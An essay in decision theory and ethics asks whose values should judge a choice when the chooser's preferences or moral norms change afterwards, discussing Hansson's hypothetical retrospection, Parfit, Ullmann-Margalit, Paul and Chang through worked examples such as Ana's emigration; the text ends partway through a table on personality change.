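# Whose values judge a decision when values change afterwards

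## The question of whose standards apply

People judge a decision when they make it and again after living with the results, and many treat the later judgment as the better one. A parent, for example, tells a reluctant child that she will one day be grateful for her piano lessons. In hypothetical retrospection, a method from the ethics of risk, a person applies the same idea before choosing by imagining how they would judge the choice from different possible futures.

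By the time someone reviews a decision, they may want different things than they did when it was made, or their society's views of right and wrong may have changed. Sometimes the decision itself caused the change. For example, an adult may love the piano because of the lessons they were given as a child. The person reviewing the decision then has to settle which standards to use. "Standards" here means whatever a person or society uses to judge a decision, including preferences, moral values and norms.

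In *Prudence*, a paper on what it takes to make the most of a life, Bricker (1980) asked, "By whose standards shall we judge which life is the best life?" He described a man who achieves all the goals he set in his youth, then looks back on his life with disgust in old age. His life went to plan by the standards of his youth but was a waste by the standards of his old age. Bricker thought neither verdict was acceptable on its own. An outsider could not settle the matter either, because whether a life spent getting rich was prudent does not depend on what other people think of wealth.

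### Ana's choice

Ana can stay or emigrate. She rates each option from 0 to 10, and the ratings express her preferences about outcomes for herself, not her moral views. She can also predict how she will rate both options some years from now, and those future ratings depend on which option she chooses.

| | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 6 | 4 |
| Ana later, if she goes | 3 | 8 |
| Ana later, if she stays | 7 | 3 |

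She currently prefers to stay. If she goes anyway, she will come to prefer the life abroad, 8 against 3, and if she stays, she will be glad she stayed, 7 against 3. Her choice is self-confirming, because taking either option leads her to approve of having taken it. "I'll be glad I did it" is therefore true of both options, so she cannot use it to choose between them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a similar case, in which a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life results.

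Ana's later ratings might instead favor whichever option she rejected. If she goes, she will come to miss the closeness she took for granted and will rate staying 8 and going 3. If she stays, she will come to prize independence and will rate staying 3 and going 7. Her choice is then self-undermining, since each option leads her to wish she had taken the other. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Cheragh, who has had a novel in her head for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above the level of the book, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call such decisions self-frustrating, and call decisions self-reinforcing when each option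 leads the person to prefer it.

In the first table, Ana would rate going 8 if she went and staying 7 if she stayed. Bykvist is sympathetic to something like comparing these two ratings, on the ground that what counts is how people feel about the life they are actually leading. The one-point difference is meaningful only if both versions of Ana use the scale in the same way, and moving abroad might make her a more generous rater without making her any better off. With the self-undermining ratings, the comparison produces a tie at 3 each.

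The present ratings of 6 and 4 also assume that Ana is rating whole futures, including her later contentment, and that she still prefers staying, perhaps because she believes in being loyal to the place where she grew up. Without this assumption, there might be no conflict between her present and later values. Bricker imagines a diner who, while ordering a huge meal, also wants dessert. If he wants it only if he will still want it when it arrives, his present self and his later, overfed self do not disagree. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, makes a similar point about a young person who loves grapes and knows she will stop liking them. She probably does not care whether her older self gets any. If Ana's wish to stay were like that, learning that she would come to love living abroad ought to raise her rating of going, and the conflict would disappear. Ideals are different.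 In Bykvist's example, a person wants to be honest in the future, even if by then they have stopped caring about honesty.

There is some evidence that migrants' values change as Ana's do. Pettigrew uses emigration as an example of a choice that changes values in a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He cites the social psychologist Anat Bardi's research on migrants whose values shift to fit their new surroundings. Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants’ value assimilation*, analysed survey answers collected from 261,830 people in 27 EU countries between 2002 and 2020, and found that immigrants' values come closer to those of natives over time. However, they measured the gap between each respondent and the native average, and they caution that a shrinking gap does not show which group's values changed. There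 is less evidence from studies that follow the same migrants over time. *The New State That We Are Building*, an article on authoritarianism, cites two such studies. Both suggested that values change with migration, but in one of them the values had returned to their old levels by a two-year follow-up. If Ana's change were temporary, it would be unclear which later Ana to consult, so the example assumes that it lasts.

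### New information and new standards

Ana might also revise her ratings without any change in her values. Suppose she moves and the firm that hired her collapses within a month. She would now rate the move badly because she has learned that it did not provide the secure job she always wanted.

*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes fundamental preferences from those derived from them. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one on learning that it is the winner. This preference derives from the new information and a fundamental preference for winning, which has not changed. A person who has to keep justifying their preferences reaches a fundamental one when they can only reply that they like one thing more than another.

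For Ana, a rough test is to imagine telling her now everything that later Ana will know. If she would then adopt the later ratings, the two of them disagreed about facts. If she would still prefer to stay, later Ana has new standards. The result will not always be clear, because some experiences teach people things and change what they want at the same time. Bykvist doubts, with good reason, that enough information would make every version of a person agree and so reduce the problem to one of information. What a fully informed person wants still depends on their character, which the options in question may change drastically.

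From here on, any review of Ana's decision, however late, uses only what she knew or had good reason to believe when she chose. The firm's later collapse therefore cannot be used to show that she should have stayed. Her forecast of her own ratings still counts, because she knows when she chooses that she will rate going 8 if she goes.

*When should we regret?* defends the view that people should not regret a decision that made sense given who they were when they made it. In one of its cases, Kim, aged 48, is a successful investment banker who no longer sees any value in her work. She wishes she had become an environmental activist and reproaches herself for having studied economics at eighteen. The paper advises her to resist this regret because at eighteen she had different values and could not have known what sort of person she would become. Ana does know what sort of person she will become,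 so in her case the argument rests only on the difference in values, and it is not obvious that this is enough.

### Preferences, moral norms and who exists

So far only Ana's preferences have changed, but her society's moral norms may change too. Suppose that by moving she leaves an ailing father in a nursing home. Her neighbours call it desertion, but thirty years later hardly anyone there would blame her. The опposite could also happen, with people approving at first and condemning her later. In either case, Ana's own ratings may stay the same. The issue is also different because it concerns what she owed her father, not which life suits her. An answer that works for preferences may therefore fail for moral norms. It seems reasonable to let later Ana decide how much she likes her new city, since she lives there. Later neighbours have no comparable authority over what she owed her father,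 and a moral view is not better simply because people came to hold it later.

A decision can also affect who exists. Ana meets someone abroad and has a daughter, who would never have lived if Ana had stayed. The move has led to a new person, whom Ana loves and who has her own interests and standards, without changing anyone's mind. If Ana had stayed, she might have had a son instead, and his existence would weigh in favor of staying. It is hard to say how either child should count in judging a choice Ana made before either existed.

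### Regret, approval and wrongness

Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, defines regret broadly, as the discomfort people feel when things seem worse, given something they value, than they might have been. Regret in this sense does not require a mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver feels it when he hits a child despite driving with perfect care, and someone who knowingly chose the lesser of two evils may feel it too. *When should we regret?* uses the word only for the pain of reproaching oneself for a decision, so it can advise Kim to shrug hers off. Part of this disagreement is verbal. In this section, "regret" has Richardson's broad sense, and "approval" means preferring the option one took to the one that one gave up. Judging a decision wrong means holding that the chooser ought to have decided differently, given what they knew at the time.

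People can enjoy what they chose yet prefer the alternative, or dislike it yet still prefer it to the alternative, more often than one might expect. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria that serves pills as starters. The pill on the sorbet menu makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, so the diner enjoys the sorbet but wishes it were ice cream. The pill on the ice cream menu makes the diner hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less, so the diner loathes the ice cream but is glad it isn't sorbet. The sorbet menu is surely the right order, even though the diner will wish for the other dessert.

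Approval can mislead in more serious matters too. Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable guides to whether someone else should have a child, because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. A father can be glad his son exists and still correctly believe that having a child at nineteen with no money was a bad decision.

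People can also judge a decision wrong without regretting it. Richardson holds that regret is fitting only if the outcome affected something the person values. Someone who cares about nothing that was at stake in Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler in 1938 has no reason to regret it, but could still call it a blunder. Because regret depends on values, later feelings are unreliable evidence about earlier choices. When Ana's values change, her regrets change too, even though the decision and her reasons for it stay the same. If she goes and is happy, her approval shows that she came to prefer life abroad, but not whether going was the right choice for her when she rated it 4.

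### Four answers

Most of the positions in the debate are versions of one of these:

- The standards that the chooser held at the time settle the matter, so Ana should stay, and going would have been a mistake however much she later enjoyed it.
- Later standards settle it, which means that she chooses well whatever she does if her ratings are self-confirming, and badly whatever she does if they are self-undermining.
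- Earlier and later standards both count, for instance through a weighted average of the ratings, and the verdict depends on how much weight each of them gets.
- Later standards count only if they formed in an acceptable way, so Ana's 8 has authority if she grew to love the new country by living there, and none if someone manipulated her into loving it.

The condition on how standards formed addresses a weakness in relying on later approval. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) describes this weakness in connection with nudges, the small changes governments make in how they present options to steer people's choices. One proposed test of a nudge is whether the people nudged would themselves judge it legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that some people will do so afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. Many theories of well-being already include a similar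 condition. Bykvist notes that it is common to count only preferences that are rational, self-regarding, autonomous and authentic, which he calls "laundered". His puzzle cases remain puzzles even though they assume the preferences are already laundered. Ana's choice also remains difficult. If the ratings of both her possible later selves meet the condition, the 8 and the 7 both count, and she still has to choose between two futures that she would approve of.

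## Judging by the values held when the choice was made

One answer to Ana's problem is to judge her choice by the standards she holds when she makes it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson built this answer into a procedure for making risky decisions. *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007) begins by criticizing expected utility, the usual tool of risk analysis. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If every life counts equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die is then as bad as one certain death. Hansson objects that hardly anyone defends a decision with this kind of calculation after an accident. Companies admit that they should have done more, or they blame someone else. They seldom argue that the accident was an acceptable part of a policy that was beneficial overall.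 He wanted a method whose results people could still defend after things had gone wrong.

### How the method works

The chooser lists the options and imagines several ways events might go after each one, which Hansson calls branches. The chooser then imagines looking back from the moment where a branch ends. The branch and that moment together make up a viewpoint. From each viewpoint, the chooser considers whether the decision was morally acceptable, meaning permissible but not necessarily the best possible. The chooser takes into account everything that happened between the decision and that moment, so harm along the way counts even if it has left no trace by the end.

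The imagined reviewer knows how things turned out but has to judge the decision by the information available at the time, and in each branch may appeal to all the others. In one of Hansson's examples, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily, and the alarm never goes off. He can still defend the purchase by pointing to the branches in which a fire broke out and the alarm saved lives. If there is a fire, he may regret not having bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he can still think he was right not to buy it, because a fire was improbable and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

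Nobody can go through every branch, so Hansson's rule of thumb is to find, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. He expects this to keep the search fairly close to the present, since the effects of choosing one option over another become less certain further into the future. The branches should also be comparable. Suppose someone can have either 10,000 euros in a month or a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 30,000 euros in a year. They should imagine looking back after a year, because after a month they would know the result of only one option.

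If an option is acceptable from every viewpoint that could follow it, the chooser should take it. Sometimes no option is. After a serious accident that people had thought very unlikely, they nearly always conclude that they should have done something differently. But the precautions that would have satisfied them may be too costly to defend in the likelier branches where nothing happens. Hansson treats this as a kind of moral dilemma and gives a fallback rule. Let f(a,v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, with 0 for no violation. The chooser finds the highest value of f for each option and takes an option for which that value is lowest:

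choose a to minimise max<sub>v</sub> f(a,v)

Suppose that sprinklers would use up the money the factory owner had set aside to replace machines that injure workers' hands at another site. He might score his options like this, with invented numbers:

| | After a fire | After no fire | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Alarm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sprinklers | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Having no system scores 3 even if nothing happens, because he still gambled with his workers' lives. Every option scores above 0 somewhere, so none is fully acceptable, and the fallback rule picks the alarm. A rule that simply guarded against the worst outcome would pick the sprinklers, since a fire does least damage with them. Hansson's rule differs because f does not measure how bad an outcome is. It measures how wrong the decision was, and it already takes account of how unlikely a fire was. (Hansson's formula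 lets v range over all viewpoints, but in his summary of the method he tests an option for acceptability only from viewpoints where the person took it. The table follows the summary.)

The two columns of scores seem odd because a perfectly clear-headed reviewer who has to use the information and moral values of the time would give each option the same score in both. Whether a fire broke out cannot change how well the owner decided. Hansson considers a version of this worry, asking why anyone should go forwards and backwards in imagination when they could think about the options directly. He answers that hindsight, even when imagined, makes people think more seriously and concretely, which can change what they conclude. This seems right, since a fire is easy to dismiss as a small probability until one pictures it. But it makes the method more an aid to noticing things than a separate standard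 of right and wrong. Hansson may not mind, because he presents the method as a framework for argument and not as a complete moral theory.

### The present-values rule

The imagined reviewer stands in the future but uses the moral values that the chooser holds while deliberating. Hansson defends this present-values rule by arguing that only the moral values people hold when they make a decision bind them. They have no reason to apply values that they expect to acquire but do not now endorse. A hypothetical retrospection is therefore a claim about how someone would judge the decision later if their values did not change. He adds that the rule is easy to follow, because people find it difficult to imagine reasoning with moral values they don't have.

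The argument works well against the mistake of treating predicted approval as a reason to act. Suppose a police recruit knows that most officers in her town come to see small bribes as harmless after ten years in the job. She can predict that she will one day approve of having taken bribes, but this gives her no reason to take one now.

In a footnote, Hansson treats personal preferences differently from moral values. He thinks it is often reasonable to take expected changes in preferences into account, though he admits that the distinction is not always clear.

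This splits Ana's decision in two. Her ratings of life at home and abroad are preferences, so she may count the ratings she expects to give later. What she owes her ailing father is a moral matter, so she has to judge it by what she thinks now, even if she expects it to trouble her less after some years abroad. The division seems sensible. What a person will want is one of the facts about a possible future, like what they will earn, and the chooser can weigh it using present moral values. On this reading, the footnote is hardly an exception to the rule. A parent choosing a school, for example, can consider what the child will enjoy at fifteen without adopting the values of a fifteen-year-old.

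Ana's loyalty to the place where she grew up is harder to classify. If it is a moral value, she has to hold it fixed, and it counts against going in every future she imagines. If it is a preference, she may take into account that it will fade, and going looks better. The method could therefore lead her to opposite choices depending on the classification, and Hansson gives her no test for making it. She might ask whether she wants to be loyal even in a future where she no longer cares about loyalty, as Bykvist's honest person wants to stay honest. But some ideals that pass this test are not moral ones. A young poet may want to go on writing even if she would one day be happier selling insurance, and few people would call that a moral value. It is probably more useful to distinguish passing tastes from ideals like these, which include some of what Hansson would presumably call preferences.

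Some decisions have effects long after the people who made them are dead. For futures in which the chooser can no longer reason, Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator with the chooser's moral standards. An official deciding whether to approve a store for toxic waste might imagine someone standing next to a leaking tank in 200 years who shares the official's views about what people owe to later generations. This is consistent with the rule, but the people living near the tank might care far more or far less about clean soil than the official does. The official considers how the decision might harm them but does not judge it by their values.

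### When the real reviewer has other values

Hansson says his method aims to ensure that, whatever happens, the decision will be acceptable "from the perspective of actual retrospection". On the next page, he defines the imagined reviews in terms of values that do not change. These statements are consistent only if the person who actually looks back still holds the same values.

Suppose that twenty years later, the factory owner has come to believe that preventing injuries, however many, never justifies leaving people exposed to a risk of death. He scores his old options again, still using only what he knew when he chose:

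| | After a fire | After no fire | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Alarm | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Sprinklers | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Buying the alarm was wrong by his new values, even if there was no fire. He followed the method correctly and had no bad luck, but he still condemns the result.

Hansson criticized expected utility for a similar instability. His own method protects a decision against later events, but not against a change of mind about morality. No method that holds present values fixed can achieve his aim if it is taken literally. The more modest claim that later events alone should not overturn the verdict is still useful, for example to someone who runs a chemical plant.

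In his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson seems to have settled for the modest claim. According to student notes on the book from the study site StudySmart, its criterion of decision-stability is that information arriving after a decision should not disturb the conviction that the decision was right. In this form, the criterion does not cover changes in values. Student notes are a weak guide to the details of his argument, but these clearly indicate that he kept the present-values rule, since the review still has to rest on the values people have when they deliberate.

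They also give a reason that goes beyond his 2007 argument, which is that people tend to accept what the future brings and be content with it. This is a good reason to distrust later approval like Ana's, but a much weaker reason to distrust later condemnation like the factory owner's, because he became stricter with himself rather than more accepting.

In 2007, Hansson concentrated on decisions that affect other people. *Reflecting on the Future*, a chapter of the book (Hansson 2013), extends the method to risks that involve no conflict between individuals, including those that affect only the person who takes them. Ana's move is such a risk if we leave out her father. Judging decisions like hers depends mostly on preferences, so the unclear line between preferences and values matters more.

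### Can anyone be safe from later reproach?

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that rational people should always act so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. Hansson cites Bernard Williams and Charles Larmore, who both objected that people looking back on a choice will judge it by preferences that have changed since they made it.

Williams added that the choice being judged partly shapes the later self. People might compare possible lives by what they would want in each, but those preferences, though relevant, differ from life to life. They might instead compare all the lives by what they want now, a fixed standard that may have little to do with some of those lives. Hansson's rule uses a fixed standard despite this drawback, and his footnote about preferences can be seen as an attempt to make the standard somewhat more relevant.

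Williams also thought that some choices can be justified only by how they turn out. His example is a simplified version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family and goes to Tahiti without knowing whether he will succeed as an artist. Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that, for Williams, Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, and has none if he fails. How he fails also matters. Lacking the talent would show that he was wrong to go, whereas a shipwreck on the way would leave him without a justification but would not prove him wrong. Hansson's method rules out justifying the choice by its outcome, because nobody can know in advance how good the paintings will be. On the moral question, Hansson seems to be right. Even Williams accepted that the family could go on complaining however great the art was, and Lang reasonably wonders what the justification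 is worth then.

Larmore objects that nobody can rationally plan a whole life at one moment, because people find out what is good for them by living, according to *Once in a Lifetime* (2019), a blog post about his essay "The Idea of a Life Plan". At twelve, the blogger wanted to be a neurosurgeon, and only later realized that he was squeamish and that his hands shook when he held a surgical instrument. He discovered facts about himself, but Larmore also had in mind kinds of value that a person has not yet come across. Mintoff (2009), who defends life plans, replies that a sensible plan is stable but open to revision after important changes. He also thinks that people in a stable society can learn a good deal from others who already lead the kind of life they are considering. Larmore and Mintoff are discussing a person's own good, not morality. Still, if Mintoff is right, people can sometimes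 foresee what they will come to value, because others have already been through the same change.

### Justified relative to who one was

Another answer to the critics is that later reproach, though common, is often mistaken. *When should we regret?* advises the banker Kim not to reproach herself for studying economics. It bases this advice on a general account of justification, in which a decision was justified if the person's values, projects and commitments at the time supported it, given the reasons they could have known about. By the same account, Joe's regret about studying physics is appropriate, even though he has had a successful career in it. He wanted to study music but chose physics because his parents wished it, and so went against his own values at the time.

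This account of regret complements the present-values rule. Hansson addresses which values people should use before they decide, and under this account they should use the same ones when they look back. The factory owner could then consider his new values better than his old ones without reproaching himself for the alarm.

However, *When should we regret?* allows foreseeable regret to count. Someone who knows they always regret over-eating has a reason to stop, and if they carry on, their regret will be appropriate. This is compatible with Hansson's footnote, because the diner presumably already prefers not to feel ill later. The over-eating example does not show that people should also take foreseen changes in their moral values into account. But Kim could not foresee her change, so her case gives less support to Hansson's rule when people can foresee a change in their moral values.

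The account has a more serious problem when the decision harmed someone. A landlord who cared only about his rents might evict families without a qualm, and those decisions would fit his values. If he later became ashamed of them, it would be strange to tell him that he had nothing to reproach himself for. Kim wronged nobody by studying economics, which is probably why the advice to shrug off her regret sounds reasonable.

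### Two Russian landowners

One of the best cases for the present-values rule comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind.

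If the socialist gave weight to the values he expects to have, he would have a reason to leave himself a way out because he may become more selfish. That seems wrong. He believes that the peasants should have the land, and their claim is no weaker if he later stops caring about it. The present-values rule supports his precaution because, by the values he holds now, losing his ideals is a risk he is right to prepare for.

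Parfit's view of personal identity complicates the case. He held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which is a matter of degree. Where the psychological connections are weak, he thought, past commitments may bind the later self less. If the middle-aged landowner is almost a different person, it is less clear that the young socialist has the authority to bind him. The socialist could reply that he is acting for the peasants' sake, and that people who give away property always limit what their later selves can do.

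The rule looks worse when the change goes the other way. A hypothetical conservative heir believes that peasants are born to serve, and is about to spend several years working alongside them. All his cousins who did this came home ashamed of their old opinions, and he expects he will too. So he makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. By his present values, this is as sensible as the socialist's precaution, and Hansson's argument applies equally well to him. By that argument, he has no reason to apply values that he expects to acquire but does not endorse now.

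But he does seem to have a reason. His cousins changed their minds by getting to know the people they had been judging, which is a common way to discover that one was wrong. His forecast is already evidence that his present view is mistaken. The socialist's forecast is not evidence against his own view, because living comfortably on rents is unlikely to improve anyone's judgement about who should own the land. The present-values rule does not account for this difference in how the two men's values would change.

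A defender of the rule might reply that the heir's present values probably include wanting to be right about morality. If so, they already give him a reason to leave the question open, and so not to bind himself, until he returns. He need not defer to later moral views in general, which may be worse than his own. This is a good reply, but it only works for people who have some doubt about their own views. An heir who is certain that he is right, and thinks his cousins have simply gone soft, will still ask for the promise, and by the present-values rule he will have decided well.

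## Decisions that change the person who decides

The conservative heir's cousins seem to have come home wiser, but most large changes in a person's values are harder to classify, because the person ends up different without being clearly better or worse. In *Opting* (1985), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that the usual theory of rational choice does not cover decisions that lead to such changes. She compared the theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Choosing a different life is too large a decision for the theory, and choosing one sweet from a bowl of identical ones is too small, since nobody has a reason to prefer any of them and people just pick.

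### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit called a big personal decision "opting" if it meets four conditions. It abruptly changes the person's core beliefs and desires. They cannot undo it, or could do so only with prohibitive difficulty. They know both of these things in advance and believe that they have a real choice. The option they rejected stays on their mind, and they may go on judging their life by comparing it with the one they turned down. Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who could become either a concert pianist or a mathematician.

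Ana's move might qualify, even though she could always fly home. After some years abroad, her values would have changed, so moving back would not restore her old life.

People who convert also know their lives are about to change, but they do not feel they have a choice. Afterwards they typically condemn their old way of life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live among the peasants. People who drift know they are making decisions but do not notice that the decisions are big. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described how a series of small commitments can lock someone into a career or a marriage they never decided on.

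Drifting is a problem for any rule that judges a decision by the values the person held when they made it. Suppose a young lawyer who wants to defend poor tenants takes one case for a property company to pay off her debts. The work interests her more than she expected, so she takes another case, and fifteen years later she runs the company's evictions. Each step may have been reasonable by the values she held when she took it, but at the start she would have been appalled by where the steps led. Under the rule, she has nothing to reproach herself for, because she never decided to become this person.

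Ullmann-Margalit's own advice looks uncomfortably similar. She thought people could reasonably break a big decision into small, reversible steps. Someone offered a university post abroad might first teach there for a term, then take the family for a year. Ana could do the same. She would learn a lot, but each stay might also change her a little, so by the time she decided whether to continue, she would not be quite the same person who wanted a trial. But unlike the lawyer, she knows where the steps may lead and can decide before she starts what would make her stop.

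### The man who feared becoming boring

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit told the story of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. She called him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want to have New Person's preferences, but New Person seemed to approve of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answered the question of whether he had chosen rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

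Part of the disagreement may be about facts. Old Person knew that he would become boring, but perhaps he did not know that he would be happy. If knowing this would have reassured him, he and New Person had the same standards. But he might have said that being contentedly dull was what he was afraid of, in which case their standards do conflict.

Old Person's standards do not seem to settle whether he chose well. His new life is a bad one by those standards, but he enjoys it and no longer holds them. New Person's approval does not count for much either, because the choice may have been self-confirming. If he had remained childless, he might have been just as pleased to have escaped his friends' fate. Ullmann-Margalit supposed that second-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer) were crucial to making sense of the story. They explain the conflict but do not resolve it, since Old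 Person's favor his outlook and New Person's favor the new one.

Baumann's *What Will Be Best for Me?* (2018) concludes that such questions often have no answer. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and will strongly prefer whichever life she gets. Bricker and Bykvist would compare how well each life satisfied the preferences she had while living it. Baumann doubts that anyone can make this comparison, because people's satisfaction depends on the options they have in view, and their happiness depends on what they have experienced and how demanding they have become. He also sets Simone's present preferences aside, arguing that she is deciding on behalf of her future self. That seems too quick in Old Person's case, because Old Person objects to becoming New Person at all.

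Ullmann-Margalit had a more general reason for pessimism. She argued that people always reason from within some framework of values, so they cannot have reasons for choosing the framework itself. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, replies that this treats a person's values like the axioms of a deductive system, when they are much less orderly. People lose faith in communism or in life on a kibbutz after seeing where it has led, and only then question the ideals behind it. This describes the heir's cousins well, but it fits Old Person less well, because watching his friends become parents had confirmed his standards.

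### Paul's two kinds of transformation

In 1985, Ullmann-Margalit was thinking of people who cannot foresee their new outlook. Old Person foresaw his rather accurately and still had a problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul separated these difficulties in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name, an experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a trivial example. An experience transforms someone personally if it changes features such as their core preferences or life goals. Having a first child, Paul's main example, does both.

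Expected utility needs a value for every possible outcome, and each kind of transformation causes a different problem for it. With epistemic transformation, one of those values is missing. Paul thinks that people making a personal decision value an outcome by imagining what it would be like for them, and they cannot do this for an experience unlike any they have had. With personal transformation, the person has more than one set of values. Even if Ana can rate every outcome, staying comes out ahead on her present ratings, while going comes out ahead on the ratings she would have abroad. Expected utility can be calculated from either set, but the calculation does not determine which set to use.

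The gap is probably easier to fill than Paul allows. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they see. It is rational to look, even without knowing what it will be like. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, though they may forecast both badly. Paul objects that someone who relies on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, because the values have to be their own. But if Ana asks ten emigrants how homesick they were and then decides how much homesickness she is prepared to bear, she is surely still making her own decision.

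Better forecasts would not help with personal transformation. Some philosophers even doubt that the later self is the same person in the sense that matters for self-interest. Rebecca Chan raises this objection to Pascal's Wager, in which non-believers stand to gain infinite happiness if they come to believe. She argues that if faith would turn them into someone else, the happiness would not benefit them. This doubt seems exaggerated for most big decisions, since people save for retirement without knowing whether they will like who they become.

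Since people cannot know what the experience will be like, Paul argues that they should instead ask whether they want to find that out and discover who they will become. A couple could then rationally have a child for the sake of discovery, whether or not they turned out to enjoy being parents.

McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, objects that discovery is often the wrong kind of reason. It would not be acceptable for an expectant mother to say she had become pregnant to discover what being a parent was like. She ought to mention something like wanting to love and care for a child. Paul thinks that the unknown feel of an experience might outweigh everything a person does know about it, but Villiger reports the objection that it might then also outweigh the value of discovery. The proposal is also little use to Ana, who would become someone new, and so discover something, whether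 she went or stayed. Nor does it avoid the choice between earlier and later standards, because the chooser values curiosity now but may not after the experience.

### Choosing by who one is now

In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) denies that a special problem arises when an event that follows from a choice transforms the chooser. One of her examples is Mike May, who regained partial sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he could not know exactly what seeing would be like, but he could have estimated, in her illustration, a 50% chance that it would be thrilling, 35% that it would be confusing and depressing, and 10% that it would be frightening. He had been thrilled, confused and frightened before, so he could put a rough value on each. She also thinks that how seeing would feel was a fairly small part of his decision. He was choosing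 between two lives, and he could know in advance that sight would make him less dependent on other people.

Chang suggests that a person whose preferences are going to change can use their present ones, provided that these take account of what they can find out about the future. Suppose a woman wants to remain childless for the sake of her career. She can talk to friends who felt the same and had children anyway, and look up how often parents' attitudes to work change. Learning that she might be ecstatic could persuade her to take the risk, or only make her less reluctant. Learning that she might be miserable but deluded about it could put her off further. Chang accepts that the weight she gives such forecasts will depend on what she is like now.

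So decision theory can give an answer, but the later self may have good reason to reject it. Old Person could follow Chang's advice perfectly by learning that he would be happy, deciding that being happily dull was worse than being unhappily dull, and remaining childless. If he had a child anyway, New Person would disagree with him, and Chang's advice would give neither of them a reason to defer to the other. Chang mentions the alternative of ranking the two sets of preferences by what an ideal self would want if it knew all the relevant facts. Bykvist's doubt about full information applies here, because someone still has to decide what character the ideal self has.

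People may also form their preference first and collect the evidence afterwards. A note in *Big Decisions* quotes the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, who was using a balance sheet to decide whether to move to another university. Halfway through, she said, "Oh, hell, it's not coming out right!" and looked for more pluses to put on the other side.

McQueen also starts from the present, but from a person's commitments. He describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go. McQueen calls the values, commitments and social roles that a person endorses their practical identity, and thinks that integrity requires acting on it. He considers the objection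 that going may change Julia's practical identity, and asks why this should matter to her now, when she can neither predict nor control the change and wants her actions to express what she values.

This is convincing for Julia, partly because the patients need a doctor whatever she comes to feel about them. It is much less so when a person can predict the change, as Ana can, and when nobody else's needs are at stake. A person's identity also may not favor either option. A devoted daughter who is also an ambitious engineer can act with integrity whether she stays or goes.

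Chang has an answer for some choices of this sort. She calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A person can then commit to one of them, which gives them a new reason for it. The choice itself changes the person in such cases, and Chang finds them more interesting than cases in which a later event does. On her view, people cannot commit their way out of reasons that already settle the matter, so a gangster cannot justify an assault by committing himself to it. If Ana's options were on a par, she could commit to the new country and become someone with a special reason to make a life there, but she could just as well commit to staying. The account explains how Ana might settle the choice without regarding it as arbitrary, but not which option she should choose.

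### How well people foresee their own changes

Chang's advice depends on people making reasonable forecasts of how they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people expect to change much less than they probably will. In its study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. They then compared, for example, the changes that 18-year-olds predicted with the changes that 28-year-olds remembered. People predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older people but remained even after 50.

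The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, which they had studied in another 7,519 adults. A separate survey had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart, and the researchers calculated how closely the two measurements agreed. Higher figures mean less change.

| Personality over ten years | Agreement |
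|---|---|
| Measured twice | 0.52 |
| Present compared with remembered past | 0.51 |
| Present compared with predicted future | 0.65 |

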